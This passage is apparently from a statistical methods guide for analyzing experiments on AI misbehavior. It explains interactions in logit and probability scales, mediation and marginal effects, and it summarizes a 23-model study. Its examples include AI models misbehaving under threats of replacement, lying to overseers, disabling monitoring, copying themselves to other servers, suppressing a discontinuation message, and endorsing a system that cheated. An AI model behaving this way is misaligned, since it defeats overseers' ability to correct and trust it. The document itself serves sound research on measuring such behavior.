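The threat multiplies the odds of misbehavior by 4 for both AI models, A and B, under each wording. The wording has no effect on A but a large effect on B. A researcher who leaves the wording out of the regression gets a threat coefficient of 1.39 for A and 0.92 for B, and may report that B is less sensitive to threats.

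This comparison is an interaction between the threat and the AI model. If *modelB* is 1 for runs of B and 0 for runs of A, one regression covers both:

log odds of misbehavior = −1.39 + 1.39 × threat + 0.42 × modelB − 0.47 × (threat × modelB)

The interaction coefficient of −0.47 is the difference between the two threat coefficients. With 1,000 runs per cell, it is 3.4 standard errors from zero, so the false difference would look well established.

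Like any interaction, a difference in an effect between AI models can have opposite signs in percentage points and log odds. Bloome and Ang (2022), in *Is the Effect Larger in Group A or B?*, call this "flipped signs" and provide inequalities for checking whether it affects a comparison. They report that about a third of the articles in the journal *Demography* in 2018–2019 used regressions in which signs can flip.

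As before, experimenters can remove the false difference by adding the wording and its product with the AI model to the regression, but only if they have recorded the wording.

### Allison's diagnosis and test

Sociologists rarely have repeated observations of the same person, so they have looked for a statistical correction. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, illustrated the problem with data on the promotion of 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each additional published article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women, and the difference was significant. The coefficients on the other four variables were also closer to zero for women. Allison suggested that women's careers varied more in ways the data did not record, which would shrink all of their coefficients even if women got as much credit as men for each article.

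The regression can estimate only the ratio α/σ, where α is a factor's effect on the latent tendency and σ is the spread of the unmeasured variation. A group with a larger σ therefore has smaller coefficients than another group, even if every α is the same in both groups.

Allison's correction uses the fact that a larger σ shrinks all of a group's coefficients in the same proportion. If a researcher assumes one variable has the same true effect in both groups, the ratio of its two coefficients shows how much the groups differ in σ. The researcher can then use that ratio to adjust the other coefficients.

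Allison first tested whether any true effect differed between the men and women, while allowing their σ to differ, and found no significant difference (p = 0.13). A second test allowed only the effect of articles to differ, and that difference was no longer significant. The apparent advantage for men could therefore have come from unmeasured variation.

To use this method on the two AI models, the experimenters need a second factor. Suppose they add a goal conflict to some of the runs without a threat, and it doubles the odds of misbehavior for both AI models under each wording. If they leave wording out of the regression, the goal conflict's coefficient is 0.69 for A and 0.48 for B, so the ratio of B's coefficient to A's is 0.70. Dividing B's threat coefficient of 0.92 by 0.70 gives 1.31, which is close to A's 1.39.

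The correction fails if the goal conflict really affects the two AI models differently. Suppose it triples B's odds under each wording but only doubles A's. The goal-conflict coefficient for B is then 0.74, the ratio is 1.07, and the corrected threat coefficient for B is 0.86, which makes the false difference slightly larger.

Allison also acknowledges that the method cannot detect a real difference that affects every coefficient in the same proportion, however large the sample. This is a serious weakness for AI safety, because if a developer trained an AI model to respond half as strongly to every kind of pressure, a researcher using the test would attribute the improvement to unmeasured variation. A change of sign is better evidence of a real difference. If a threat raises misbehavior in one AI model and lowers it in the other, a difference in σ between the models cannot fully explain the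 result, as long as the threat does not itself change σ.

### Heterogeneous choice regression

Williams (2009) argues in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* that Allison's method can have serious problems and should not be used routinely. According to the course slides *Interactions and Sample Comparisons with Categorical Models*, Williams treats Allison's method as one of a larger class of models called heterogeneous choice regressions, and prefers the general version because it does not need the same key assumptions.

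A heterogeneous choice regression has one equation for the tendency and another for the spread of the unmeasured variation. A simple version for the two AI models is

log odds of misbehavior = (b₀ + b₁ × threat + b₂ × modelB) / e^(c × modelB)

The numerator describes the tendency, and the denominator allows B to have a different spread. Researchers can add other variables to the denominator that they think also affect the spread, such as the seriousness of the harm. They then no longer have to assume that only the AI model affects the spread, but they have to choose the right variables for each equation.

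They also cannot add the product of *threat* and *modelB* to the numerator of this regression. It would then have five unknowns, and the experiment supplies only four pooled rates. Kuha and Mills show that researchers can fill the gap with different assumptions that fit the data equally well but imply different effects. Applied to the two AI models, three such assumptions give these results, in units in which A's spread is 1 and the threat's effect on A is 1.39:

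| Assumption about AI model B | B's spread | Threat's effect on B's tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread as A | 1 | 0.92 |
| Same tendency as A without a threat | 1.43 | 1.31 |
| Same effect of the threat as on A | 1.51 | 1.39 |

All three rows predict rates of exactly 27.5% and 48.7% for B, so more runs would not help the researcher choose between them.

Long and Mustillo (2018), in *Using predictions and marginal effects to compare groups in regression models*, found the same ambiguity in real data on diabetes among 16,226 older Americans. A standard test suggested that being female lowered the log odds of diabetes more for white people than for nonwhite people (p = 0.009). With Allison's correction, the p-value was 0.16 when they assumed that income had equal effects in both groups, 0.01 when they assumed this for age and physical activity, and 0.12 when they assumed it for obesity.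 They had no substantive reason to prefer any of these assumptions.

### Comparing predicted probabilities

Long and Mustillo recommend comparing effects on the probability instead, because the rescaling of the coefficients doesn't change the predicted probabilities. In their data, being female lowered the probability of diabetes by 5.1 percentage points for white people and 1.5 points for nonwhite people. The difference of 3.6 points was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.09).

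The threat adds 30 percentage points to model A's incident rate and 21.2 to model B's. The second difference, B's increase minus A's, is −8.8 points, with a standard error of 2.9 if there are 1,000 runs per cell. A researcher can correctly report that the threat causes fewer extra incidents in B than in A across this mix of wordings.

Under wording 2, the threat adds 30 percentage points for both AI models, so the whole gap between them comes from wording 1, where B starts at only 5%. Differences in percentage points between AI models partly reflect their baseline rates, so this gap doesn't show that B is less sensitive to threats.

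In an example that Long and Mustillo use to argue against odds ratios, a variable raises the probability from 20% to 40% in one group and from 1% to 2.6% in another. The odds ratios are almost equal (2.67 and 2.64). But a reader who sees only the changes of 20 and 1.6 percentage points cannot tell whether the second group responds less or starts near zero. Readers need each AI model's baseline rate as well as the change.

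Experimenters who put three or more AI models into one regression should also check which runs the software averages over. To estimate how much B's misbehavior rate differs from A's, the software may predict the rate for every run in the dataset with *modelB* switched on and then off. For runs of AI model C, that means predicting the behavior of a system that is both B and C. Curran, Meyer and Wu (2026), in *Misleading Estimates from Nonlinear Models with a Binary Outcome*, simulated this mistake with probit regressions. Two groups had rates of 5% and 25%, and an irrelevant third group with a rate of 45% made up half the sample. Averaging over all three groups overstated the true difference of 20 percentage points by 38%. To avoid this, experimenters should average only over the two groups being compared.

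A comparison can also mislead if the AI models face different scenarios. *Quantities of Interest for Interactions* (Serrano-Serrat, 2026) distinguishes comparing groups at the treatment levels each experiences from comparing them at the same levels. The results can differ when the treatment's effect is nonlinear and the groups experience different levels of it. Suppose experimenters strengthen the threat separately for each AI model until some misbehavior appears. If A then faces mild threats and B severe ones, the average effect of a slightly stronger threat could differ between them even if both would respond identically to any given threat. Using the same mix of threats for both avoids this.

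### What a claim about propensity refers to

Kuha and Mills think the worry about σ matters only to researchers who study the latent tendency itself. They see no need to correct comparisons of a yes/no outcome, because it has the same meaning in both groups. They examined 84 articles that analyzed yes/no outcomes and cited Mood's paper. None explicitly distinguished the observed outcome from a latent one, and most were clearly about observed events such as deaths or marriages. In 17% of the articles, the researchers could have been interested in a latent variable such as academic ability or intensity of pain. Almost all of those articles had started with a finer measurement and reduced it to two categories.

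They quote a 1951 complaint by Joseph Berkson about studies of poisons, in which researchers used the number of animals that died at each dose to estimate how much the animals' tolerance varied. Berkson wrote that such researchers might be measuring "something that in fact does not exist at all." He argued that anyone who believes in a tolerance should say what it might be, so that independent experiments can look for it.

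Researchers who write about an AI model's "propensity" to misbehave could mean at least three things.

If the claim is about the rate in a stated set of scenarios, Kuha and Mills's reply applies fully, and 4 for A and 2.5 for B are both correct odds ratios for an equal mix of the two wordings. They add that effects always depend on the group in which researchers measure them, and that this is not a flaw. However, their groups are populations that exist independently of the study, such as the men and women of a country. In an AI experiment, the experimenter usually chooses the mix of wordings, so the claim is only as interesting as that mix. Using only one of these wordings, for example, would make the two odds ratios equal.

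**The response within a given scenario.** Allison argues that researchers studying causes should usually prefer effects on individuals to population averages. An experimenter can run one exact prompt many times, so the odds ratio of 4 under each wording can be observed without any assumption about a latent tendency.

Järviniemi and colleagues try to infer latent traits that explain behavior across scenarios, such as a propensity for self-preservation. The worry about σ is real for this aim, and it can arise even with a single AI model. Suppose an AI model misbehaves in 20% of runs without a threat. The threat lowers its average tendency to misbehave by 0.2 but doubles σ, the spread of the unmeasured variation. The log odds become (−1.386 − 0.2)/2 = −0.793, so the misbehavior rate rises to 31%. The logit coefficient is +0.59, although the threat made the AI model slightly less inclined to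 misbehave on average and much more erratic.

Kuha and Mills recommend measuring a latent variable with at least three indicators. In an AI experiment, these could be whether the AI model lies to its overseer, whether it disables monitoring and whether it copies itself to another server. A statistical measurement model can then estimate the latent variable from all three. To compare two AI models, researchers must also assume that at least two of the indicators relate to the latent variable in the same way in both. That assumption would fail if, for example, one developer had trained its AI model specifically never to copy itself. Experimenters whose judge already rates the severity of misbehavior should keep those ratings instead of reducing them to a yes or a no.

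### Comparing regressions fitted to the same runs

Researchers often want to know how much of a factor's effect passes through another variable, called a mediator. Suppose an experimenter records whether the AI model's written reasoning mentions protecting itself. Such a mention appears in 40% of runs without a threat and in 60% of runs with one. These are the misbehavior rates:

| | No mention | Mention | All runs |
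|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 5% | 50% | 23.0% |
| Threat of replacement | 17.4% | 80% | 55.0% |

In a linear regression, the researcher could estimate how much of the threat's effect passes through the mediator by subtracting the threat's coefficient with the mediator included from its coefficient without it. In the logistic regressions here, the coefficient is 1.407 without the mediator and 1.386 with it. The researcher might conclude that almost none of the threat's effect passes through the mentions, even though the threat makes mentions more common and mentions go with much more misbehavior.

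The threat's coefficient barely changed because adding the mediator lowered and raised it by similar amounts. Adding the mediator removes the part of the threat's effect that passes through the mediator, which lowers the coefficient, but also reduces the unexplained variation, which raises it. Karlson, Holm and Breen (2012), in *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit*, developed a method to separate these two changes, now known as the KHB method.

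1. Fit the full logistic regression, with both the threat and the mediator. The coefficients are 1.386 for the threat and 2.944 for a mention.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the mediator from the threat. Here it is 0.4 + 0.2 × threat. Subtract this prediction from the actual value (1 for a mention, 0 for none) to get a residual for each run. A run with a threat and a mention has a residual of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.
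3. Fit the logistic regression again with the residual in place of the mediator. The threat's coefficient is now 1.975.
4. Subtract the first threat coefficient from the second. The difference, 1.975 − 1.386 = 0.589, is the part of the effect that passes through the mediator. It is 30% of the total.

The method works because the threat and the residual together contain the same information as the threat and the mediator. The two logistic regressions therefore predict the same rate for every run and leave the same amount of variation unexplained. But the residual is uncorrelated with the threat, so the threat's coefficient includes the indirect effect. The threat raises the share of mentions by 0.2, and multiplying this by the mediator's coefficient of 2.944 gives an indirect effect of 0.589. The small drop from 1.407 to 1.386 therefore combines a fall of 0.589 from mediation with a rise of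 0.568 from rescaling.

The same steps also show when a change in a coefficient is entirely rescaling. For AI model B, adding the wording to the regression raises the threat's coefficient from 0.92 to 1.39. Because the threat is equally common in both wordings, the linear regression in step 2 has a slope of zero. The threat's coefficient is therefore 1.39 in both of the logistic regressions in these steps, so the whole increase is rescaling. In *A note on a reformulation of the KHB method*, Breen, Karlson and Holm describe another way to get the same estimates that makes it easier to compare several regressions in a sequence.

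The KHB method assumes that the threat and the mediator do not interact in log odds. Karlson, Popham and Holm (2021), in *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits*, also show that its percentage describes the effect within groups defined by the mediator, and can differ from the percentage for the whole population. In one of their examples, the two figures are 26.8% and 31.9%. To get the population percentage here, the researcher would average the rates as if half of the runs with the threat and half of the runs without it contained a mention. The threat would then raise the rate from 27.5% to 48.7%, which lowers its log odds ratio from 1.407 to 0.917, or by 35%.

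Researchers can also avoid the rescaling problem by reporting the pooled odds ratio, which *Marginal Odds Ratios* (Karlson and Jann, 2023) calls a marginal odds ratio. For AI model B, it is 2.5 whether or not the regression includes the wording. *On marginal and conditional parameters in logistic regression models* (Stanghellini and Doretti, 2018) derives an exact formula that links the coefficients with and without a yes/no mediator, so a researcher can calculate the distortion from leaving it out.

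None of these methods makes coefficients comparable between AI models. The KHB method gives two regressions on the same runs a common scale, but the indirect effect of 0.589 is still in units of one AI model's unexplained variation. The 30% is a ratio, so the scale cancels out and a researcher could compare it with another AI model's percentage.

Comparing coefficients also cannot show that the mediator causes misbehavior. The experimenter randomizes the threat but not what the AI model writes, and aggressive wording might produce both the mentions and the misbehavior. To test whether the mentions cause misbehavior, the experimenter would have to insert or delete them at random and let the AI model continue from the edited text.

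## Computing and reporting marginal effects in a factor experiment

Most of the misreadings described so far come from reading effects directly off logit coefficients. The alternative is to predict misbehavior rates from the fitted regression and compare them. For an on/off factor, the marginal effect is the predicted rate with the factor on minus the predicted rate with it off.

### Which runs a marginal effect describes

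In the invented experiment, the threat of replacement adds 6 points without a goal conflict and 20 with one. A researcher can summarize the threat's effect as a single number in three ways.

- The average marginal effect is the mean of the threat's effects over all runs. Half of the runs have a goal conflict, so it is 13 points.
- The effect at the mean is the threat's effect in one imaginary run, in which every other variable has its average value. Here *conflict* would be 0.5, and the effect is 12.7 points.
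- The effect at chosen values is the threat's effect in a situation that the researcher specifies, such as the 20 points in runs with a goal conflict.

According to *Consumer response to media information*, a study of reactions to news that grapefruit interacts with some medicines, researchers who calculate an effect at a single point usually choose the mean. This is a poor choice for a factor experiment because a factor such as goal conflict is either present or absent, so no scenario matches the mean. The effect at the mean can also be far from the average effect. In the earlier example with two wordings, the threat adds 12.4 points under wording A and 30 under wording B, an average of 21.2. Halfway between the wordings in log odds, the threat raises the rate from 18.7% to 47.9%, an effect of 29.2 points.

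Kümpel and Hoffmann (2022), in *A Formal Framework for Generalized Reporting Methods in Parametric Settings*, treat all such quantities as weighted averages under a distribution the researcher chooses. An effect at a single point is then an average with all the weight on that point.

### The calculation

The average marginal effect and the second difference take six steps.

1. Fit the logistic regression, including the product of *threat* and *conflict*.
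2. Predict the misbehavior rate for every run with *threat* set to 1, leaving the run's other variables as they were.
3. Predict it again for every run with *threat* set to 0.
4. Subtract the second prediction from the first. The result is 6 points for each of the 400 runs without a goal conflict and 20 points for each of the 400 with one.
5. Average over all 800 runs, which gives 13 points.
6. For the interaction, repeat steps 2 to 5 with *conflict* set to 1 in every run, then with *conflict* set to 0 in every run, and subtract. This gives 20 − 6 = 14 points.

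In a 2×2 experiment, these steps only reproduce the table of rates. They become useful when the regression has many factors and few runs share exactly the same settings.

The predictions come from a logistic curve that may be wrong. Freedman (2008), in *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression*, points out that random assignment gives no reason to believe in that curve. But he also proves that averaging the predictions works in large randomized experiments even if the curve is wrong. In one of his simulations, with 5,000 subjects and an outcome that did not follow a logistic curve, the true difference in log odds between treating everyone and treating no one was 0.939. The treatment's logit coefficient averaged 1.134, while averaging the predicted probabilities and then converting the averages to log odds gave a difference of 0.937.

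This works because maximum likelihood makes the predicted number of successes in each group equal the observed number, as it did for the cells of the 2×2 example. Randomization makes the two groups alike in everything else. The same reasoning applies to the second difference if the regression includes the product term, because the predicted and observed numbers then match in all four combinations of threat and conflict. Without the product term they may not match, which is another reason to include it. Freedman expects that the result does not hold exactly for probit regression, although the error he calculated was small.

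A factor with three or more levels needs the same care as a comparison of three or more AI models. If a mild and a severe threat are separate on/off variables, the software may average over impossible runs with both threats at once. To check for this mistake in published work, Curran and colleagues recalculated 32 outcomes from four papers that compared several groups or treatments. For 13 of them, the average changed significantly (at the 10% level) when they used only the relevant groups. An experimenter can avoid the problem by entering the threat as one variable with three levels (none, mild or severe), so that the software replaces one level with another.

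### How the average depends on the weights

The 13-point average effect depends on how often the experimenter included a goal conflict. If three quarters of the runs had one, the average effect of the threat would be 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 20 = 16.5 points, even though the AI model would behave the same in every cell. If a share w of the runs has a goal conflict, the average effect is 6 + 14w points.

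The 14 in this formula is the second difference. Zhao and Ding (2021), in *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments*, prove in general that changing the weights changes a factor's average effect by the change in the share times the second difference, so the weights don't matter if the second difference is zero. Here, raising the share from one half to three quarters adds 0.25 × 14 = 3.5 points.

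They recommend choosing weights that fit the question. If a company expects goal conflicts in a third of its runs, the relevant effect of the threat is 10.7 points, whatever share of the experiment's runs had them. If it expects them in 1% of runs, the relevant effect is 6.1 points.

Political scientists have dealt with the same issue in conjoint surveys, which ask people to choose between profiles with randomly assigned attributes. In one experiment described in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014), each respondent saw five pairs of fictional immigrants and chose which one of each pair to admit. The immigrants differed in nine attributes, including education, profession and language skills. The paper introduced the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the change in the probability of choosing a profile when one attribute changes, averaged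 over the distribution of the other attributes. According to *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), the AMCE is still one of the quantities that conjoint studies most often estimate.

An average marginal effect in a scenario experiment is the same kind of quantity as the average marginal component effect (AMCE) in a conjoint experiment, except that the outcome is misbehavior instead of choice. Hainmueller and colleagues note that researchers estimate an AMCE, often without realizing it, whenever they collapse a 2×2 experiment into two groups and compare the averages. The corresponding quantity for interactions is the average component interaction effect, a second difference averaged over all remaining attributes.

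*MoCa* (2023) used the AMCE to measure how features of short stories affected AI models' causal and moral judgments. It took the stories from published psychology experiments and argued that the features should be random because the stories came from many different studies. Experiments that assign the factors at random don't need this argument, and it is a weak substitute for random assignment because psychologists who write about a particular kind of harm may also tend to write about a particular kind of intention.

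Because a researcher could exaggerate an effect by choosing convenient weights, Hainmueller and colleagues asked researchers to state and justify their weights, and suggested weighting all combinations equally by default. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) reviewed political science articles from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% used equal weights, and that fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text.

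Averaging with equal weights can give unrealistic cases too much influence. De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which 1,583 people chose between fictional political candidates. Two thirds of the fictional Republicans were neutral on abortion or in favor of abortion rights, but only 3 of 296 real Republican legislators were. With equal weights, being a woman lowered a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen by 0.09 points, which was not significant. With weights based on real members of Congress, being a woman was a disadvantage for Republicans and an advantage for Democrats.

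Realistic weights require knowing how often factors occur together, and not only how often each one occurs. The invented experiment with a third factor, an instruction to pursue the goal at all costs, shows why. The threat adds these amounts to the misbehavior rate:

| | No goal conflict | Goal conflict |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | +6.0 points | +20.0 points |
| Instruction | +26.0 points | +18.2 points |

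Suppose half of a company's runs have a goal conflict and half have the instruction. If the two occur independently, the threat's average effect is 17.6 points. If they always occur together, it is 12.1 points, and if they never do, it is 23.0. To calculate the average effect, a researcher who knows only how often each factor occurs has to assume there is no three-way interaction, which is false here.

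*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2023) extends earlier results on the meaning of the AMCE so that they apply to any distribution of attributes. But reweighting can't supply information about a combination that the experimenter never ran, or correct the rates if the experimenter reworked the scenario until the AI model misbehaved.

### When an average hides opposite signs

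Averaging can also make an interaction disappear. In the three-factor example, the second differences of +14 and −7.8 points would average to zero if 64% of the runs had the instruction. Greene objects to average interactions because of cases like this.

The average is still the right number for some purposes, such as estimating how many extra incidents the interaction causes across all of a company's runs, where the positive and negative effects should cancel. A researcher who wants to know whether a goal conflict strengthens the threat's effect should report both second differences, because it does so in only one of the two situations.

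With more factors, the researcher can plot the second difference for a pair at each combination of the other factors' settings. In an experiment with twelve on/off factors, each pair has 1,024 of these combinations, so it helps to plot the second difference against the predicted misbehavior rate. If the points lie on both sides of zero, the researcher should warn readers that the average combines positive and negative second differences.

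If the regression has no product terms involving the other ten factors, all of the variation in such a plot comes from the shape of the logistic curve. The researcher should therefore also calculate the second difference from the raw rates, at least separately for runs with and without each important factor. In the three-factor example, this comparison gives a third difference of −7.8 − 14 = −21.8 points, which the researcher can test like any other contrast between cells.

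Serrano-Serrat recommends showing the predicted outcomes, the interaction at each level of the treatment, and the average interaction, because none of them is enough alone. For the predicted outcomes, he suggests 84% confidence intervals rather than 95%. If two estimates are independent and have equal standard errors, their 84% intervals stop overlapping when the difference becomes significant at the 5% level. These conditions often fail when misbehavior rates differ a lot, so comparing the intervals cannot replace a test of the difference.

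### Two ways to average an interaction

Serrano-Serrat distinguishes two average interactions. The difference in conditional average marginal effects (D-CAME) compares groups using each group's own treatment levels. The average interactive partial effect (AIPE) compares the groups at the same treatment level, then averages these comparisons over the levels in the whole sample.

Suppose that threats come in three strengths, and that the misbehavior rate is 5% with no threat, 10% with a mild one and 30% with a severe one, whether or not there is a goal conflict. Making the threat one step stronger adds 5 points if there was no threat and 20 points if there was a mild one. Now suppose the experimenter used mild threats mostly in runs with a goal conflict. (Severe threats cannot get any stronger, so the calculation leaves those runs out.)

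| | Share with no threat | Share with a mild threat | Average effect of one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal conflict | 80% | 20% | 8 points |
| Goal conflict | 20% | 80% | 17 points |

The D-CAME is 17 − 8 = 9 points, but the AIPE is zero because the goal conflict has no effect at any given threat strength. A researcher who saw only the 9 points might wrongly conclude that a goal conflict makes the AI model more sensitive to threats.

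Serrano-Serrat shows that the D-CAME equals the AIPE plus a term for the difference between the groups' treatment levels. That term is zero if the treatment levels have the same distribution in both groups, or if each step has the same effect. An experimenter who assigns threat strength independently of the goal conflict meets the first condition, apart from chance differences. With the same mix of threats in both groups, both quantities in the example would be zero.

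Survey researchers cannot count on this. Serrano-Serrat analyzed about 155,000 responses to the European Social Survey to see whether exposure to industrial robots affects people's attitudes to immigration differently depending on their education. The D-CAME was 0.33, while the AIPE was close to zero and not significant. Highly educated people were less exposed to robots, and the effect of robots flattened out at high exposure. At the same exposure, people with more and less education responded similarly.

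An on/off threat has only one possible step, so the distribution of threat levels cannot cause this problem, but the other variables can still differ between the groups. For example, with the San Francisco traffic data in *Testing for interaction via average change in probabilities*, the same regression gives a second difference of 6.0 points in R and 5.9 in Stata. The R code averages over the men and women who were actually stopped, who differ in age and time of day, while the Stata command treats every driver first as a woman and then as a man. In a randomized experiment, the two methods should agree closely unless the experimenter discards runs, such as those the judge could not classify, more often in some cells than in others.

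### Standard errors when runs share a wording

The delta-method standard error of 5.0 points for the second difference assumes that all 800 runs are independent. Runs that share a wording are not independent if the experimenter wants to generalize to other scenarios of this kind. Hainmueller and colleagues face the same problem with respondents who each make several choices. They warn that the default standard errors are likely to be substantially biased, and recommend clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation between observations from the same respondent. In an AI experiment, the cluster is usually the wording or the base scenario.

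Suppose the invented experiment used ten wordings, with 20 runs of each wording in each cell. The experimenter can calculate a second difference for each wording. If the wordings did not truly differ, chance would give the ten second differences a standard deviation of about 16 points, and the standard error of their average would be 16/√10, or about 5 points. If the observed standard deviation is 22 points instead, the standard error is 22/√10, or 7.0 points.

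With only ten clusters, the usual multiplier of 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval is too small. It gives an interval from 0.4 to 27.6 points, which excludes zero. The correct multiplier for ten independent numbers is 2.26, which gives an interval from −2 to 30 points. This interval includes zero, so the interaction that looked well established with 800 independent runs is now uncertain.

Running the same ten wordings ten times as often would reduce the standard error only from 7.0 to about 5 points. Spreading the original 800 runs over 100 wordings, with two runs of each wording per cell, would reduce it about as much. If the experimenter cares only about these ten wordings, however, the variation between them is not a source of error, and clustering is unnecessary.

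The bootstrap is an alternative that works for any marginal effect. The researcher draws ten wordings at random with replacement, keeps all the runs of each, refits the regression and recalculates the second difference. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. With as few as ten wordings, this interval also tends to be too narrow. If the researcher used the data to decide which product terms to keep, each repetition should make that decision again, as Serrano-Serrat advises for choosing the shape of a curve.

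Resampling can also produce a cell with no misbehavior. The baseline cell has 4 misbehaving runs out of 200, so about 18 in every 1,000 resamples of individual runs would contain none of them. In those resamples the interaction coefficient is infinite, but the four rates still give the second difference.

Bayesian researchers can work from posterior draws instead of a special formula. Their software produces thousands of these draws, each a plausible set of coefficients given the data and the prior assumptions. Kümpel and Hoffmann define every marginal effect as a function of the coefficients, so the researcher can calculate the second difference for each draw and report the mean and the middle 95% of the results. With a flat prior on the rate in each cell, the second difference in the invented experiment has a mean of 13.9 points and a standard deviation of 5.0.

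The order of converting and averaging matters because the logistic function is nonlinear. For the baseline cell, converting each draw's log odds to a rate and then averaging gives 2.5%, while averaging the log odds first and then converting gives 2.2%.

### Linear regression as an alternative

A researcher who wants effects in percentage points could also fit an ordinary linear regression to the yes/no outcome (economists call this a linear probability model). Gomila (2021), in *Logistic or linear?*, recommends this to psychologists for estimating treatment effects, based on simulations and data from 24,191 students at 56 middle schools.

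Linear regression is a safe choice if every combination of factors has its own term, because it then reproduces every rate and second difference exactly, as in the 2×2 example. Zhao and Ding also show how to get an average effect with any weights directly from the coefficients. For example, if the researcher subtracts 0.75 from *conflict* before fitting, the coefficient on *threat* becomes 16.5 points, the average effect when three quarters of runs have a goal conflict.

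The researcher should replace the default standard errors with robust ones, which allow the outcome to vary more in some cells than in others. Without a goal conflict, the default standard error for the threat's effect is too large (3.5 points instead of 2.2), and the effect of 6 points is significant only with the robust one. With a goal conflict, the default is too small (3.5 points instead of 4.5).

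Problems arise when the regression has fewer terms than combinations. Suppose a linear regression for the three-factor example includes every two-factor product but not the three-factor product. With equal numbers of runs in each cell, the coefficient on *threat × conflict* is 3.1 points, which is the correct average second difference. But the regression implies the same second difference with and without the instruction, when the true values are −7.8 and +14. It also predicts a misbehavior rate of −0.7% in the baseline cell.

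The blog post *consistency and the linear probability model* (2019) explains that linear regression recovers the correct coefficients in large samples if all the true rates follow the linear equation, which requires every prediction to lie between 0 and 1. It argues that Gomila's simulations never seriously violated this condition, so they are weak evidence about experiments in which some rates are close to 0% or 100%. It adds that linear regression often estimates the rates reasonably well even when the true rates follow a logistic curve.

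A logistic regression with only the *threat × conflict* product fits the three-factor example perfectly because the example defines the instruction as adding 2 to the log odds in every cell. If the instruction had instead added a fixed number of percentage points, the linear regression would have fitted perfectly and the logistic one would not. When the two regressions give clearly different second differences, the researcher should follow Freedman's slogan, "Cross-tabulation before regression," and go back to the raw rates.

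### Software

The R package marginaleffects carries out the calculation in a few lines. In this sketch, `runs` is a dataset with one row per run:

```r
library(marginaleffects)

fit <- glm(misbehavior ~ threat * conflict,
           family = binomial, data = runs)

# average marginal effect of the threat
avg_comparisons(fit, variables = "threat", vcov = ~wording)

# first differences, without and with a goal conflict
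avg_comparisons(fit, variables = "threat", by = "conflict",
                vcov = ~wording)

# second difference
avg_comparisons(fit, variables = "threat", by = "conflict",
                hypothesis = "b2 = b1", vcov = ~wording)
```

`threat * conflict` includes both factors and their product. `vcov = ~wording` clusters the standard errors by wording, and `hypothesis = "b2 = b1"` subtracts the first row of the previous output from the second. In Stata, `margins` computes the first differences and `lincom` subtracts one from the other.

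For conjoint surveys, Barari, Berwick and colleagues wrote the package cjoint, which estimates the AMCE, and de la Cuesta and colleagues wrote factorEx, which estimates it for a chosen target distribution. Serrano-Serrat's package dcameaipe calculates the D-CAME and the AIPE for continuous treatments.

### A results table and a reporting list

For the invented experiment, a complete table of results could look like this:

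| Quantity | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 4 of 200 (2%) | |
| Threat only | 16 of 200 (8%) | |
| Goal conflict only | 40 of 200 (20%) | |
| Both factors | 80 of 200 (40%) | |
| Effect of the threat without a goal conflict | +6.0 points | 1.8 to 10.2 |
| Effect of the threat with a goal conflict | +20.0 points | 11.2 to 28.8 |
| Average effect of the threat (goal conflict in half of runs) | +13.0 points | 8.1 to 17.9 |
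| Second difference | +14.0 points | 4.3 to 23.7 |
| Intercept (log odds with neither factor) | −3.89 | −4.88 to −2.90 |
| Interaction coefficient | −0.47 | −1.67 to 0.73 |
| Ratio of odds ratios | 0.63 | 0.19 to 2.08 |

*Factors coded 0/1. The intervals treat all runs as independent.*

The researcher could write that the threat raised the misbehavior rate by 14 points more with a goal conflict than without one, and that the data do not show whether it multiplied the odds by a larger or smaller factor when there was a conflict.

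Any report of such an experiment should include:

- The number of runs and of misbehaving runs in each cell, so that readers can calculate either interaction themselves. If there are too many cells to print, the researcher can publish the counts as a data file and print them for each pair of factors discussed.
- Both the second difference and the interaction coefficient, with confidence intervals. A p-value alone does not show how large an interaction the data leave open.
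- The intercept and the coding of the factors. Without a goal conflict, a threat coefficient of 1.45 means an increase of 6 points if the baseline rate is 2%, but 32 points if it is 20%.
- The weights behind every average, and the reason for choosing them.
- The number of distinct wordings or scenarios, and whether the standard errors are clustered by them.
- The scale on which the researcher planned to test the interaction, recorded before the runs began. Because the two tests can disagree, a researcher who chooses the scale afterwards can choose the result.

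## What published misbehavior experiments show about their interactions

Few experiments on AI misbehavior published in 2026 report enough data to calculate an interaction in both percentage points and log odds. Some give odds ratios without baseline rates, and others give percentage-point changes from a single baseline. The largest, by Järviniemi and colleagues, is an exception because it publishes its counts and transcripts.

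### Twelve factors without product terms

Järviniemi and colleagues tested 23 AI models in 11 environments, simulated workplaces where a model can do something humans would disapprove of. In one, the model can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing it. They varied twelve scenario factors and collected 628,653 runs. Six of the factors, such as a threat of replacement or human review of the model's actions, change what the model could gain or lose by misbehaving. The others include the scenario's date and instructions about acting independently.

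The regression has a separate intercept for each combination of AI model and environment, and adds one effect per factor on the log-odds scale. It has no product terms, so each factor has the same odds ratio whatever the settings of the other factors. Pooling AI models or environments also requires assuming that the odds ratio is the same in all of them.

The effects in percentage points still vary. A factor that doubles the odds raises a rate of 2% to 3.9%, an increase of 1.9 points, but it raises a rate of 50% to 66.7%, an increase of 16.7 points. This matters here because the rates run from 0% to almost 100%. In one environment, the AI model Llama 3.3 70B recommended deploying a system in 7,107 of 7,118 runs, despite evidence that the system had cheated on its tasks. The paper describes an odds ratio of 2 as loosely meaning a doubled rate. That is about right for a starting rate of 2%,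 but a starting rate of 50% rises by only a third.

Without product terms, any second difference calculated from these coefficients comes only from the shape of the logistic curve, so it is not evidence of an interaction.

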